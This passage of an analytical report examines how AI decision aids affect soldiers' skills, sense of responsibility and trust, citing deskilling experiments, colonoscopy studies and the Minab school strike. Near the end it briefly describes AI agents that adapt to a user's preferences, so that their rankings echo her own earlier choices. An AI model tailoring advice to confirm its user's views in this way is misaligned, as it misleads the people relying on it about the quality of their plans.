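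Trainee surgeons have tried something close to Brook's method. According to the review *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education*, feedback from a language model led them to change their surgical plans, and the model prompted them to reflect instead of deciding for them. The changed plans were not necessarily better, so this mainly shows that people will reconsider a plan they have already made.

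### Experiments on learning with AI

Most of the evidence on how AI affects learning is civilian. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a large field experiment in a Turkish high school in late 2023, in which nearly 1,000 students received one of three kinds of help with mathematics. According to Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, each of the four 90-minute sessions consisted of a teacher's lesson, a practice period and a test taken without any help. During practice, some students had only their textbooks and notes, some had an ordinary chatbot, and some had a chatbot that gave step-by-step hints instead of answers.

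Students who used the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group during practice but 17% lower on the test. Those who used the chatbot that gave hints scored 127% higher during practice and about the same as the textbook group on the test.

Most students with the ordinary chatbot just asked it for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. So they may have done worse because they practised less, because they copied wrong methods, or both. Teachers had also given the hint-giving chatbot the correct solutions, so the comparison can't show whether the hints or the correct solutions protected learning.

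A later set of experiments helps to separate the two. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave online volunteers an assistant that already had the right answer to every problem. Their second experiment analysed 585 people, some of whom solved 11 fraction problems with the assistant and the rest without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it were right 71% of the time, compared with 77% for the others. A reading test with 168 people found a larger gap, 76% against 89%. Using the assistant therefore hurt people's later performance even though it had the right answers.

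People who said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers scored 65% on the final fraction problems, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarification scored 76%. The two groups had scored about the same on a short test beforehand, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have been more determined to begin with.

Liu and colleagues also found that people gave up more often after losing the assistant, although the difference in the second experiment could have been due to chance. The volunteers could skip a problem without penalty. A lieutenant who loses her AI assistant still has to plan a route, but she could stop looking for a better one sooner.

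These studies probably apply best to military classrooms, where students learn a procedure, practise it and take a test. They are weaker evidence about tactical judgement, which has no set of correct answers to test against. Both studies tested people immediately, so they can't show what anyone would remember a month later.

Students may not notice the damage. In the Turkish school, those who had used the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as the textbook group. So if soldiers tell their commander that AI isn't weakening their skills, their answer is only weak evidence.

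### Programmers learning a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment with 52 programmers in much the same position as staff officers who have to learn unfamiliar software on the job. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

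The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz. The other group averaged 67%, according to the summary by Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research, though Anthropic's chart shows about 65%. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent several minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. This matters for armies that plan to have people supervise machines, because supervisors need to find errors, and the AI group had learned least about how to do that.

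Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people with AI by how they used it:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
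| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the ranking is only suggestive. The two highest scorers let the AI go first, which doesn't fit the advice to plan first and compare afterwards. Perhaps people need to do some thinking of their own, and making them plan first is just a dependable way to ensure it.

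Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analysed results from 55 students who wrote short programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better programs, scoring 89% against 69%, but remembered less about them. Their recall scores were 41% against 53% straight afterwards, and 39% against 52% two days later. Neither group forgot much in between, so the ChatGPT users had apparently learned less in the first place, and a refresher two days later would have had little lost knowledge to restore.

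They also regarded only 45% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 81% in the other group. Adams had a similar difficulty with her late platoon. A person who doesn't feel that she made a choice has less reason to ask what was wrong with it. But the recall test included details of the students' own programs, and forgetting code that ChatGPT wrote is less serious than being unable to write code.

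AI can also improve learning when people use it to practise. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), 54 people learned programming methods with a plain chatbot, an AI teacher, or the same AI model inside a scenario where they wrote, ran and corrected code. When they were given two new problems a week later, those who had practised in the scenario had improved most, whether they had started with high or low scores. The experiment had no group without AI, so it supports choosing scenarios over a chatbot but can't show that either is better than a human instructor. The result is still encouraging for armies, which already train with scenarios.

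### Whether experts lose skills they already have

The students and programmers in these experiments were learning something new, but experienced soldiers risk losing a skill they already have. The closest evidence on that risk comes from doctors who search the bowel for growths that may become cancer. The doctors watch live video while software draws a box around anything suspicious, much as Maven draws them around vehicles.

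The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. If that fall reflects a real loss of skill, it is alarming that it happened within three months.

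The result may not reflect a loss of skill. The study did not randomly assign patients or doctors, and the patients examined without AI after it became available may have differed from those examined before. The doctors may also have kept the ability but searched less thoroughly. Earlier research found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on, and they could have carried this habit into examinations without it.

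A Norwegian trial reached a more reassuring result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
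|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI, but after accounting for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after using AI than before. The results do not rule out a loss of about five percentage points in either group, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

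Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, any loss might be temporary, and an average over many examinations could hide it. Suppose a doctor's detection rate drops from 30% to 22% for 20 examinations, then returns to 30% for the next 80. Her average over all 100 would be 28.4%, only slightly below 30%.

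This evidence applies fairly well to an analyst who searches drone video, because she does similar visual work professionally. But she can't count on a recovery period. She is more likely to lose her software suddenly, to jamming or a broken link, and the targets she misses on the first night matter as much as those she misses a month later. The Polish study, despite its weaknesses, is closer to her situation.

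### The competence line

Soldiers do not have time to practise everything both with and without AI. Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that the Army must therefore draw a "competence line". Leaders would decide which tasks to give to machines, which to share between people and machines, and which ones soldiers must be able to do unaided, then train and test soldiers accordingly. AI already helps the XVIII Airborne Corps to process imagery and pass targets to its artillery staff. Reid supports using AI but wants soldiers to be able to fight when it is "wrong, unavailable, or insufficient".

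These failures call for different skills. A lieutenant has to plan a route herself when the route planner is unavailable, but she only has to notice the error when it gives her a bad one. She might manage that with a rough idea of where the marshes are and how fast people walk. However, she may get no warning that the route is bad, whereas she can see from a blank screen that she needs the map.

There is a good case for letting many skills lapse. Kahn points out that early pilots had to work constantly to keep an aircraft steady, until hydraulics and autopilots took over much of the effort and pilots became supervisors. During a catapult launch, a pilot who relied on her own skill would make a crash more likely. Kahn hopes that AI will free people from technical detail to spend more time on matters such as complying with the laws of war. Preserving obsolete skills also takes time away from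 useful ones, and many skills are candidates for dropping. SCSP's *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps* examined 131 officer specialties and estimated that existing AI tools could heavily affect as much as 64% of the daily work in some of them.

A skill can look obsolete while another skill depends on it. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can do fractions, but a student who never learns them will struggle with algebra. Similarly, writing questions for a doctrine test looks like clerical work that could be handed to an AI, but the AI missed the Army's outdated question, and someone who knew the doctrine caught it.

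So a commander could ask of each skill what would happen if the machine stopped, and whether anyone needs the skill to notice the machine's mistakes. The answers might look like this:

| Skill | If the machine stops | Needed to notice its mistakes? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting a briefing | Staff send a plainer one | No | Let it lapse |
| Calculating a convoy's fuel exactly | Staff do it slowly by hand | A rough estimate is enough | Practise estimating; keep written instructions for the rest |
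| Reading ground from a map | A platoon may get lost or walk into danger | Yes | Every leader keeps it |
| Recognising vehicles in drone video | Analysts must search alone | Yes | Analysts keep it; most other soldiers need not |

A unit doesn't need every soldier to keep every skill, but it needs more than one person with each skill that matters, in case one is asleep or wounded. It should also consider how quickly people can relearn. A captain who once planned routes by hand will probably recover the skill after a few days' practice, but a lieutenant who never learned would have to be taught from the beginning. So even if experienced officers can safely let a skill lapse, it may not be safe to drop it from basic training.

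The line would have to move as technology changes. A more reliable machine weakens the case for soldiers being able to do its job themselves, but it also makes fewer mistakes for them to learn from. They may therefore need more deliberate practice at checking the machine as it improves. Practice at making moral decisions may also need protecting, for reasons beyond performance.

### Testing soldiers without the machine

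A written requirement doesn't show whether soldiers can still meet it, and neither do records of their software use. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that usage data mostly capture people using abilities they already have, not whether they are forming new ones. Adams and Brook could submit identical plans all year, and only a test without the software would show whether their own planning skills differed.

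Competitive programming offers some support for such tests. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a practice website that doesn't prevent AI use. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had reached elite contests. The paper attributes this difference to the contests' ban on AI, which selects people who use AI to support their practice and excludes those who use it as a substitute. The study is observational, and AI use may have affected talented people less. An army would also have to retrain the soldiers who fail, rather than just exclude them.

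*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) is a useful model for a unit. People in the study solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. A battalion could follow the same order by testing route planning without the software, once before receiving it and again after some months of use. Ideally, some platoons would get the software later, so that the battalion could tell the software's effect from ordinary forgetting.

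The battalion first has to set a pass mark based on what the platoon needs when the software fails, which may be well below what it achieves with the software. A commander might require a passable route within 30 minutes on at least 16 of 20 test problems. Even 20 problems give only a rough result. A soldier who solves 70% of such problems on average would pass about 24% of the time, and one who solves 90% would fail about 4% of the time. The test is good enough to decide who needs more practice, but one pass shouldn't exempt anyone for years.

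A battalion can decide how often to retrain soldiers by testing how long they can still plan without the software. Suppose all the soldiers pass after a course and then use the software daily. The battalion tests one third of them after one month, another third after three months and the rest after six, and 97%, 91% and 72% pass. If the commander needs nine in ten to be able to plan unaided, she should schedule retraining about every three months. She should not wait until the average score falls to the pass mark, because by then roughly half the soldiers would be below it. Each soldier should take only one of these tests, because recalling a skill strengthens it and repeated testing would make the skill seem to last longer than it does.

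The test should also cover checking, for example by having soldiers review some finished plans, a few with serious mistakes, and explain what they would change. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that the ability to check work may suffer even when people can still read and understand what a machine produces.

Soldiers' attitudes to the test will affect what it measures. The National Academies' *Adult Learning in the Military Context* (2024) reports that adults are most motivated when training fits their personal goals, but that military structures may limit their autonomy and so their motivation. A lieutenant ordered to navigate with a paper map may see the exercise as a formality. She will probably try harder if she has seen the software send a platoon into a river, and if she can choose which weaknesses to work on. If unaided tests can lead only to punishment, units have a reason to make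 them easy.

The National Academies also find that stress responses and support from instructors can meaningfully affect learning and performance. This suggests teaching the skill first in calm conditions, then testing it under pressure, with tired soldiers and software that fails without warning.

Transfer, the use of a skill somewhere other than where one learned it, is harder to achieve. Small Wars Journal describes a military school that has instructors question the recommendations of an AI grading assistant, on the theory that people need hundreds of repetitions before they question an AI's targeting advice under fire. This practice may well make instructors better at questioning grades, but it may not help them question targeting advice. On Kahneman and Klein's account, people develop good intuition by learning the regularities of a particular environment, and grading essays has little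 in common with identifying targets. The school could test whether its instructors catch more targeting errors than colleagues who never used the assistant.

Route-planning tests should likewise use ground the soldiers have never seen, or they will measure memory of the local training area. For less structured decisions, the Army may soon have better test material. *Boosting soldier ingenuity the focus of new Army-commissioned study* (Seck, 2026) describes a two-year project on situational judgement tests at the University of Texas at Arlington. In one scenario, a patrol has run out of fuel near a possibly hostile village and cannot reach headquarters, and the soldier has to say what they would do. The project will compare how soldiers manage alone and in groups. Michelle Martín-Raugh, who leads it, says that researchers know a lot about how well these tests work for hiring but less about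 whether they work for training. A unit could use the same scenarios to compare soldiers who practise with an AI adviser and soldiers who practise without one, as long as every soldier faces the final scenario alone, without the AI.

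## Keeping responsibility with the people who decide

A lieutenant who can plan a route without software may still feel that the choice wasn't hers when she approves a route the software planned. If the enemy ambushes her platoon, the Army will hold her responsible whatever she felt. But the feeling matters before then, because she has more reason to check a plan she regards as her own.

### Whether the decision feels like one's own

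Sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action and its effects. Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, but some people have a motive to distort their answer. For example, an officer facing an inquiry might prefer to say that the software was in control.

In 2002 Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras published a less direct method of measuring the sense of agency. People watched a fast clock hand and pressed a key, which sounded a tone 250 milliseconds later. They reported where the clock hand had been at the press or at the tone. Compared with their judgements of each event alone, they placed the press about 15 milliseconds later and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier, so the gap seemed to last only 189 milliseconds. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the gap seemed longer than it was. Psychologists call the shrinkage intentional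 binding, and many treat weaker binding as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

Bruno Berberian and colleagues applied the method in 2012 to people supervising a simulated aircraft. As the automation did more of the work, binding weakened and people reported less control. An analyst who only clicks "approve" on a finished strike package may likewise feel that the strike is less her own doing than if she had chosen the target, weapon and time. Software could also strengthen her sense that the strike is her own doing, for instance by having her choose between options and then showing her the result.

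In a military experiment that Emilie Caspar and colleagues reported in 2020, cadets and privates could give another person a painful electric shock for money, sometimes by choice and sometimes on the experimenter's orders. Working in a strict hierarchy was associated with a weaker sense of agency, even when people chose freely, but trained officers had a stronger one. Armies select their officers, so training may not be the cause. The orders also came from a person, and a machine's recommendation might have less effect.

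Critics doubt that binding measures agency at all. Marc Buehner found in 2012 that the gap also shrank when a machine pressed the button. Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues, in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), found a similar effect in people who watched a virtual hand press it. Binding may partly reflect the belief that one event caused another. The method also needs many repetitions and an effect that follows the action within moments, whereas a missile may fly for many minutes. Researchers can use it to compare two screen designs in a laboratory, but not to establish whether a particular officer felt responsible for a strike.

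### Shifting and sharing the blame

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people switch off their moral standards so they can do harm without condemning themselves. They may give killing a softer name, ignore its results, think of the victims as less than human, or say that whoever gave the order is responsible. Targeting software makes some of this easier, because it can reduce a person to a percentage score and people can say "the system nominated him" much as they would say "I had orders". It could also make disengagement harder, for example by listing the expected civilian deaths beside each option.

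Researchers usually measure moral disengagement with questionnaires that ask how much people agree with statements excusing harm. These questionnaires capture a general tendency better than what happened in one decision. A soldier who says that her headquarters told her to accept the software's list may be making an excuse or accurately describing her orders.

Nils Köbis and colleagues found in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025) that people were more likely to cheat when a machine did the reporting for them. Participants earned more money if they reported higher rolls of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% stayed honest when they instead set a goal for a machine, somewhere between accuracy and profit. Setting the goal let them profit from false reports without making any themselves. A commander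 is in a similar position when she lowers the score at which software marks someone as a militant. She knows that more of the people it marks will be civilians, but she never has to pick one. The volunteers were civilians playing for small sums, so the effect could be much larger or smaller among soldiers.

Diffusion of responsibility means that people feel less responsible when others share the responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it. Researchers measure diffusion by observing behaviour like this or by asking people to divide responsibility among everyone involved. With machines, it is better to ask each person to rate her own responsibility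 separately. If she has 100 points to divide, any points she gives the software must come out of someone's share, even if she feels as responsible as before.

Sharing a task with software may weaken a person's sense of responsibility, as sharing it with other people can. Francesca Ciardo and colleagues found in 2020 that people felt less control over an outcome when a small robot could also act, but not when they worked beside a mechanical pump. If soldiers respond the same way, encouraging them to see a machine as a teammate could weaken their sense that the decision is theirs.

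Adding a second human reviewer doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews in a flight simulator made about as many automation-bias errors as individuals, and later work with professional pilots found no clear advantage for crews either. Each person may have left the checking to the other, or the same display may have misled them both.

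### Moral injury and well-being

Moral injury is lasting distress after doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about something that violates a person's deepest moral beliefs. It typically involves guilt, shame or loss of trust, whereas post-traumatic stress disorder often centres on fear. The 2013 Moral Injury Events Scale questionnaire covers a person's own acts, other people's acts and betrayal by leaders. Some of its statements combine an event with the distress it caused, so a low score can mean either that no such event happened or that the person isn't troubled by one that did. Newer questionnaires focus on the resulting shame and loss of trust.

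A machine's recommendation could spare a soldier some guilt. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe "moral buffering", in which people hand a hard decision to a machine, often without realising it, to protect themselves from guilt. The protection may not last. Suppose an officer approves a strike in 20 seconds and learns a year later that it killed a family. She can't tell herself that she weighed the evidence carefully, and she may feel that the Army betrayed her by telling her to trust the software. An officer who had studied the same evidence for an hour might feel more responsible on the day but find the mistake easier to live with. This is plausible, but so far it is only a prediction.

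*Human-Machine Integration and Service Member Well-being* (2024), a rapid review by the Clearinghouse for Military Family Readiness at Penn State, found few studies of how working with machines affects service members psychologically. Those it found were mostly about drone operators, usually in the US Air Force, and often relied on self-reports. Drone pilots had levels of post-traumatic stress similar to those of fighter pilots. Unlike fighter pilots, who usually leave at once, they may watch a person for a long time before a strike and then see the result. This evidence is about watching people die on a screen, so it doesn't show what further effect an AI recommendation has on the operator.

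The review by the Clearinghouse for Military Family Readiness also warns of isolation, fatigue from long hours of sitting, and a loss of purpose among soldiers who only supervise machines. Soldiers might distrust a robot that could report their mistakes. These are sensible things for a unit to look out for, but the review doesn't show how common they are. It also wrongly blames the USS Vincennes's weapons system for misidentifying the airliner and firing, when the crew did both.

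### Whether AI makes soldiers' choices more ethical

Optimists point out that soldiers often kill the wrong people because they are confused or rushed. Software that detects whether someone is armed could give a frightened gunner better information sooner. It could also help a force stay within the law as fighting speeds up. But as Dobos and colleagues caution, precision is not the same as distinction, the legal duty to tell combatants from civilians, since an accurate missile will still hit a school if the crew aims at one.

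Pessimists expect soldiers who can blame a machine to take less care. They also worry about moral deskilling, the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term for the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), Ringquist and Thompson, who teach US Army officers, base their version of this worry on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and act on it. People acquire this ability by deliberating, so a commander who habitually accepts an AI system's recommendations could lose it even if every recommendation is right. Ringquist and Thompson concede that a commander who routinely ignores useful tools may lack prudence.

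Their argument is philosophical, and they report no experiment. Moral deskilling would also be harder to detect than a loss of map-reading skill, because moral questions often have no agreed answer to test against. One test would be to give officers a target file that mentions, without comment, that the strike is set for a school morning, and count how many raise the timing. An army could repeat the test with new files after a year and compare officers who had used targeting software with those who had not.

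The Australian study mentioned earlier, by Dobos and colleagues, tested whether AI labels change decisions to shoot. In 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each watched 12 short videos in the role of a gunner, using a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In one scene a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, and in the other someone walked past with a gun or a phone. Some videos had no labels, and others had correct or incorrect labels imitating those of commercial recognition software. The trainees moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot.

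Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees decided correctly. This may be because the trainees were confident in their own eyes. Dobos and colleagues suggest it may also be because they had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues conclude from the same project that some of the ethical worry about this software is premature and some of the optimism may be unfounded.

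The published coefficients suggest that trainees could not reliably judge the cabin scene by eye. If the coefficients come from an ordinary logistic model, trainees watching the sharper footage decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person held a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the person held a camera, so they would have shot the person with the camera in roughly seven cases out of ten. In the other scene, they were right about 94% of the time when the person held a phone.

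So correct labels could have prevented many mistakes, but they apparently prevented few. That is evidence against the optimists' view, at least for labels that soldiers have learned to doubt. But the uncertainty is considerable, since in the camera videos the margin of error for correct labels alone runs from about 22% to 38% correct. The study also can't settle the pessimists' claim about blame, because whether a trainee shot doesn't show how responsible she felt.

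### More lawful targets and less restraint

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that software could lead to far more destruction even if every officer took full responsibility and nobody trusted the software too much. The law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but doesn't require them, and armies leave many lawful targets alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they can't find and strike them all. Software that finds targets much faster weakens that last limit.

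Suppose that every proposed strike is lawful and will kill one civilian on average, and that a commander judges each strike proportionate. A force that strikes every target it finds will kill about 100 civilians a year if its analysts find 100 targets a year. If software finds 50 targets a day, the force will kill about 1,500 civilians in a month. Commanders are legally required to weigh civilian harm against military advantage separately for each attack, so every decision can be lawful even at the higher rate.

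The larger supply may also change how an officer chooses targets. Once she can strike all of them, she needs a reason to leave one out, whereas with only two strikes a week she had to decide which targets were worth it. In a bitter war, there may be nobody who asks for such a reason.

Shereshevsky and Shany consider stricter rules for strikes planned with AI, such as presuming a strike unlawful if civilian harm would exceed a fixed numerical limit, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Someone would have to define "high-value", and an enemy could respond by placing more of its troops among civilians.

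The war with Iran is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the number of targets struck reached 13,000 within a month. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. But American leaders made similar remarks during the wars in Korea and Afghanistan, long before Maven. Shereshevsky calls the argument theoretical and leaves open whether armies without such software would destroy less. Researchers with access to a headquarters could compare the share of known lawful targets that the headquarters left alone before and after it got the software.

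### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, 120 of them children, while other counts are higher. As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its investigation's findings. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold them until after the November elections.

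Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from unnamed officials. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation. American databases had listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility for years, although walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the neighbouring base by about 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

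Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven. Some users expected it to flag outdated records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. Work on target lists, which had once taken hours, took minutes. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site before the strike.

CNN's sources gave a different account, in which senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency", bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these alerts were in the Pentagon's target-development platform. A commander who sees a warning and overrides it isn't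 trusting the machine too much, unlike a user who makes an error of omission by assuming that software has checked a record because it gives no warning. Both could have happened, since the accounts may concern different people and different screens.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added features that check for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. These features show that such checks were possible, but not that Palantir had been responsible for providing them earlier.

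Some accounts put the fault almost entirely on people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officers and others who say the site probably came from a list that analysts had built over decades, and argues that AI could have found the school through a web search. Lawfare likewise blames the way the Pentagon selects targets. United Nations investigators found that the United States had probably committed a war crime, but their finding concerns its legal duty to verify the target, not what any reviewer was thinking.

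The press accounts can't establish a psychological cause, because several explanations fit them and the records that would separate these are secret:

| Explanation | What the records would have to show |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance on Maven | Reviewers believed it had checked the age of the intelligence, so they didn't check it themselves |
| Haste | Commanders saw the warnings and overrode them to have enough targets ready |
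| Missing information | Nothing in the systems reviewers used pointed to a school, so a careful review would have passed it too |
| Diffused responsibility | Reviewers had doubts but assumed that someone else would check |

Even with complete records of this strike, investigators would need to know how the same people handled the other targets that day, and whether staff without Maven would have approved the school from the same list. The officials who speak to reporters may have an interest in blaming the software, their commanders or the analysts. In July, according to Cohen, the military had still not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. Central Command had also restricted access to the interviews with those involved. An American official said the separate investigation was meant to replace the review. Either way, officers still approving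 strikes could not learn from the mistake.

### What a commander can check

A commander can't directly observe how responsible her staff feel, but she can look for signs that they are making decisions and not just passing them on.

Time per decision is the easiest measure to collect, because the software can log it, but the average can hide rushed decisions. If officers approve 90 targets in 20 seconds each and spend half an hour on each of another ten, the average is 3.3 minutes, even though most targets received only 20 seconds. The commander should look at the shortest times and compare them with how long it takes to open the latest image and read its date. A long time is less reliable as a sign of care, because the officer may have been interrupted by a telephone call.

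A low rejection rate can be a sign that an officer approves proposals out of habit. Suppose 5% of proposals are mistaken and an officer catches half of those. She would reject about five in every 200, with less than a 1% chance of rejecting none. An officer who has approved 200 in a row is therefore either working with much better software or catching few of its mistakes. The commander can find out which by having someone re-examine a random sample of approvals. The commander shouldn't set a target for rejections, because officers could meet it by turning down sound proposals.

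The commander can also require a written reason before approval. An officer can tick a box marked "I have reviewed this target" without checking anything, but would have to look into the target to enter the date of the newest image, the building's current use and what would make the strike unlawful. At Minab, the date alone might have led someone to dispute the target. Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer automation-bias errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Someone still has to read the reasons, or staff will start pasting in the same sentence.

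Checking must continue after the strike. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a person or a machine decides. Without these checks, a headquarters could have thoughtful written reasons for every strike and never find out that many of them were wrong.

Finally, the commander should ask who may stop a strike, and whether anyone ever has. An officer with that authority on paper may not use it if her superior is counting approvals. The commander can look at past cases, particularly at what happened to the officer afterwards. If there are none, the commander can insert a plainly doubtful target into an exercise, put the staff under time pressure and see whether anyone stops the strike. Higher authority decides whether to stop a whole campaign of strikes. The commentary *America’s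 AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause after grave civilian harm, so a junior officer who could have stopped the Minab strike would have had no power to stop the next day's strikes from the same list.

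## Building theory for what existing concepts do not explain

A commander can check how long her officers spend on each target without a theory of trust, but she needs one to predict what they will do in six months, when the software has changed, three of them have moved to other posts and the system has started writing their briefings. Existing theories of trust in machines are unreliable for such predictions because researchers have tested them mainly in short experiments with simple arrangements of people and equipment.

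### What most trust research assumes

Much of the research assumes one person, one machine that stays the same, one task and a known right answer. The aircraft test that Kahn and colleagues gave to cadets had all four. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) covers 54 experiments on human-AI teams. In 34, the team was one person and one AI. In 52, people worked on problems with set answers, though 29 also included open-ended work such as planning. In 18, the person's job was to accept or reject a recommendation.

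Research described as being about teams may involve only one person and one AI. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers, of which 27 studied one person with one AI. Fourteen of those 27 used terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" to describe their results. A reviewer who pooled them could conclude that AI helps a headquarters coordinate, based on evidence about individuals taking advice from an AI. Shi and colleagues chose the papers for variety, so their counts don't show how common the problem is.

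These assumptions have been useful because researchers need a stable machine and a right answer to calculate relative AI reliance or work out when a soldier should switch to the machine's answer. But military software now violates several of them at once.

### Machines that change

In *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) use "regime uncertainty" to mean doubt about whether an agent still follows the same rules as it did last week. Developers may have changed the model, its instructions or the tools it can use. The trust-updating rule has no term for this uncertainty, so it counts a new version's first error as another result from the old version.

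A better theory would include how much a soldier thinks an AI system's old record still counts after a new version replaces it. Suppose version one gave her 190 correct recommendations out of 200, and version two has given her 14 out of 20. She will expect the software to be right 93% of the time (204 out of 220) if she counts the old results in full, but 82.5% (33 out of 40) if she gives each old result a tenth of the weight of a new one. The lower estimate is closer to version two's record so far, which is 70%.

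If this idea is right, announcing an update should lower trust in a system with a good record and raise it in one with a bad record, because in both cases soldiers discount the record and fall back on what they expect from unfamiliar software. If the announcement raises trust in both, they are probably assuming that newer is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites findings that people often went on trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and that even a bare notice of an update could help restore trust after failures. Both findings fit the belief that newer is better, but the second also fits discounting, so a proper test would need to give the same notice for a system with a good record and one with a bad record.

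When a system changes without notice, its users have no reason to discount their past experience with it. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarises a 2025 paper by Lieutenant Colonel Shannon Beers on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and left it out of the flight manuals. Crashes linked to the software killed 346 people. Pilots who had flown earlier 737s had long experience to rely on, but they had gained it on aircraft without this software.

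A system can also change because of the person using it. Lou and colleagues describe agents that infer their user's preferences and adjust what they offer. An operations officer who likes flanking attacks may take it as confirmation when her assistant ranks them first, although the ranking came partly from her own earlier choices. Existing measures treat the advice as independent of the person who receives it. A theory of mutual adaptation would predict that her agreement with the assistant rises faster than the quality of her plans. Researchers could test this by having two officers swap assistants. If adaptation explains the agreement, each officer should agree less with the new assistant, while their plans stay about as good.

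### Influence from machine to human

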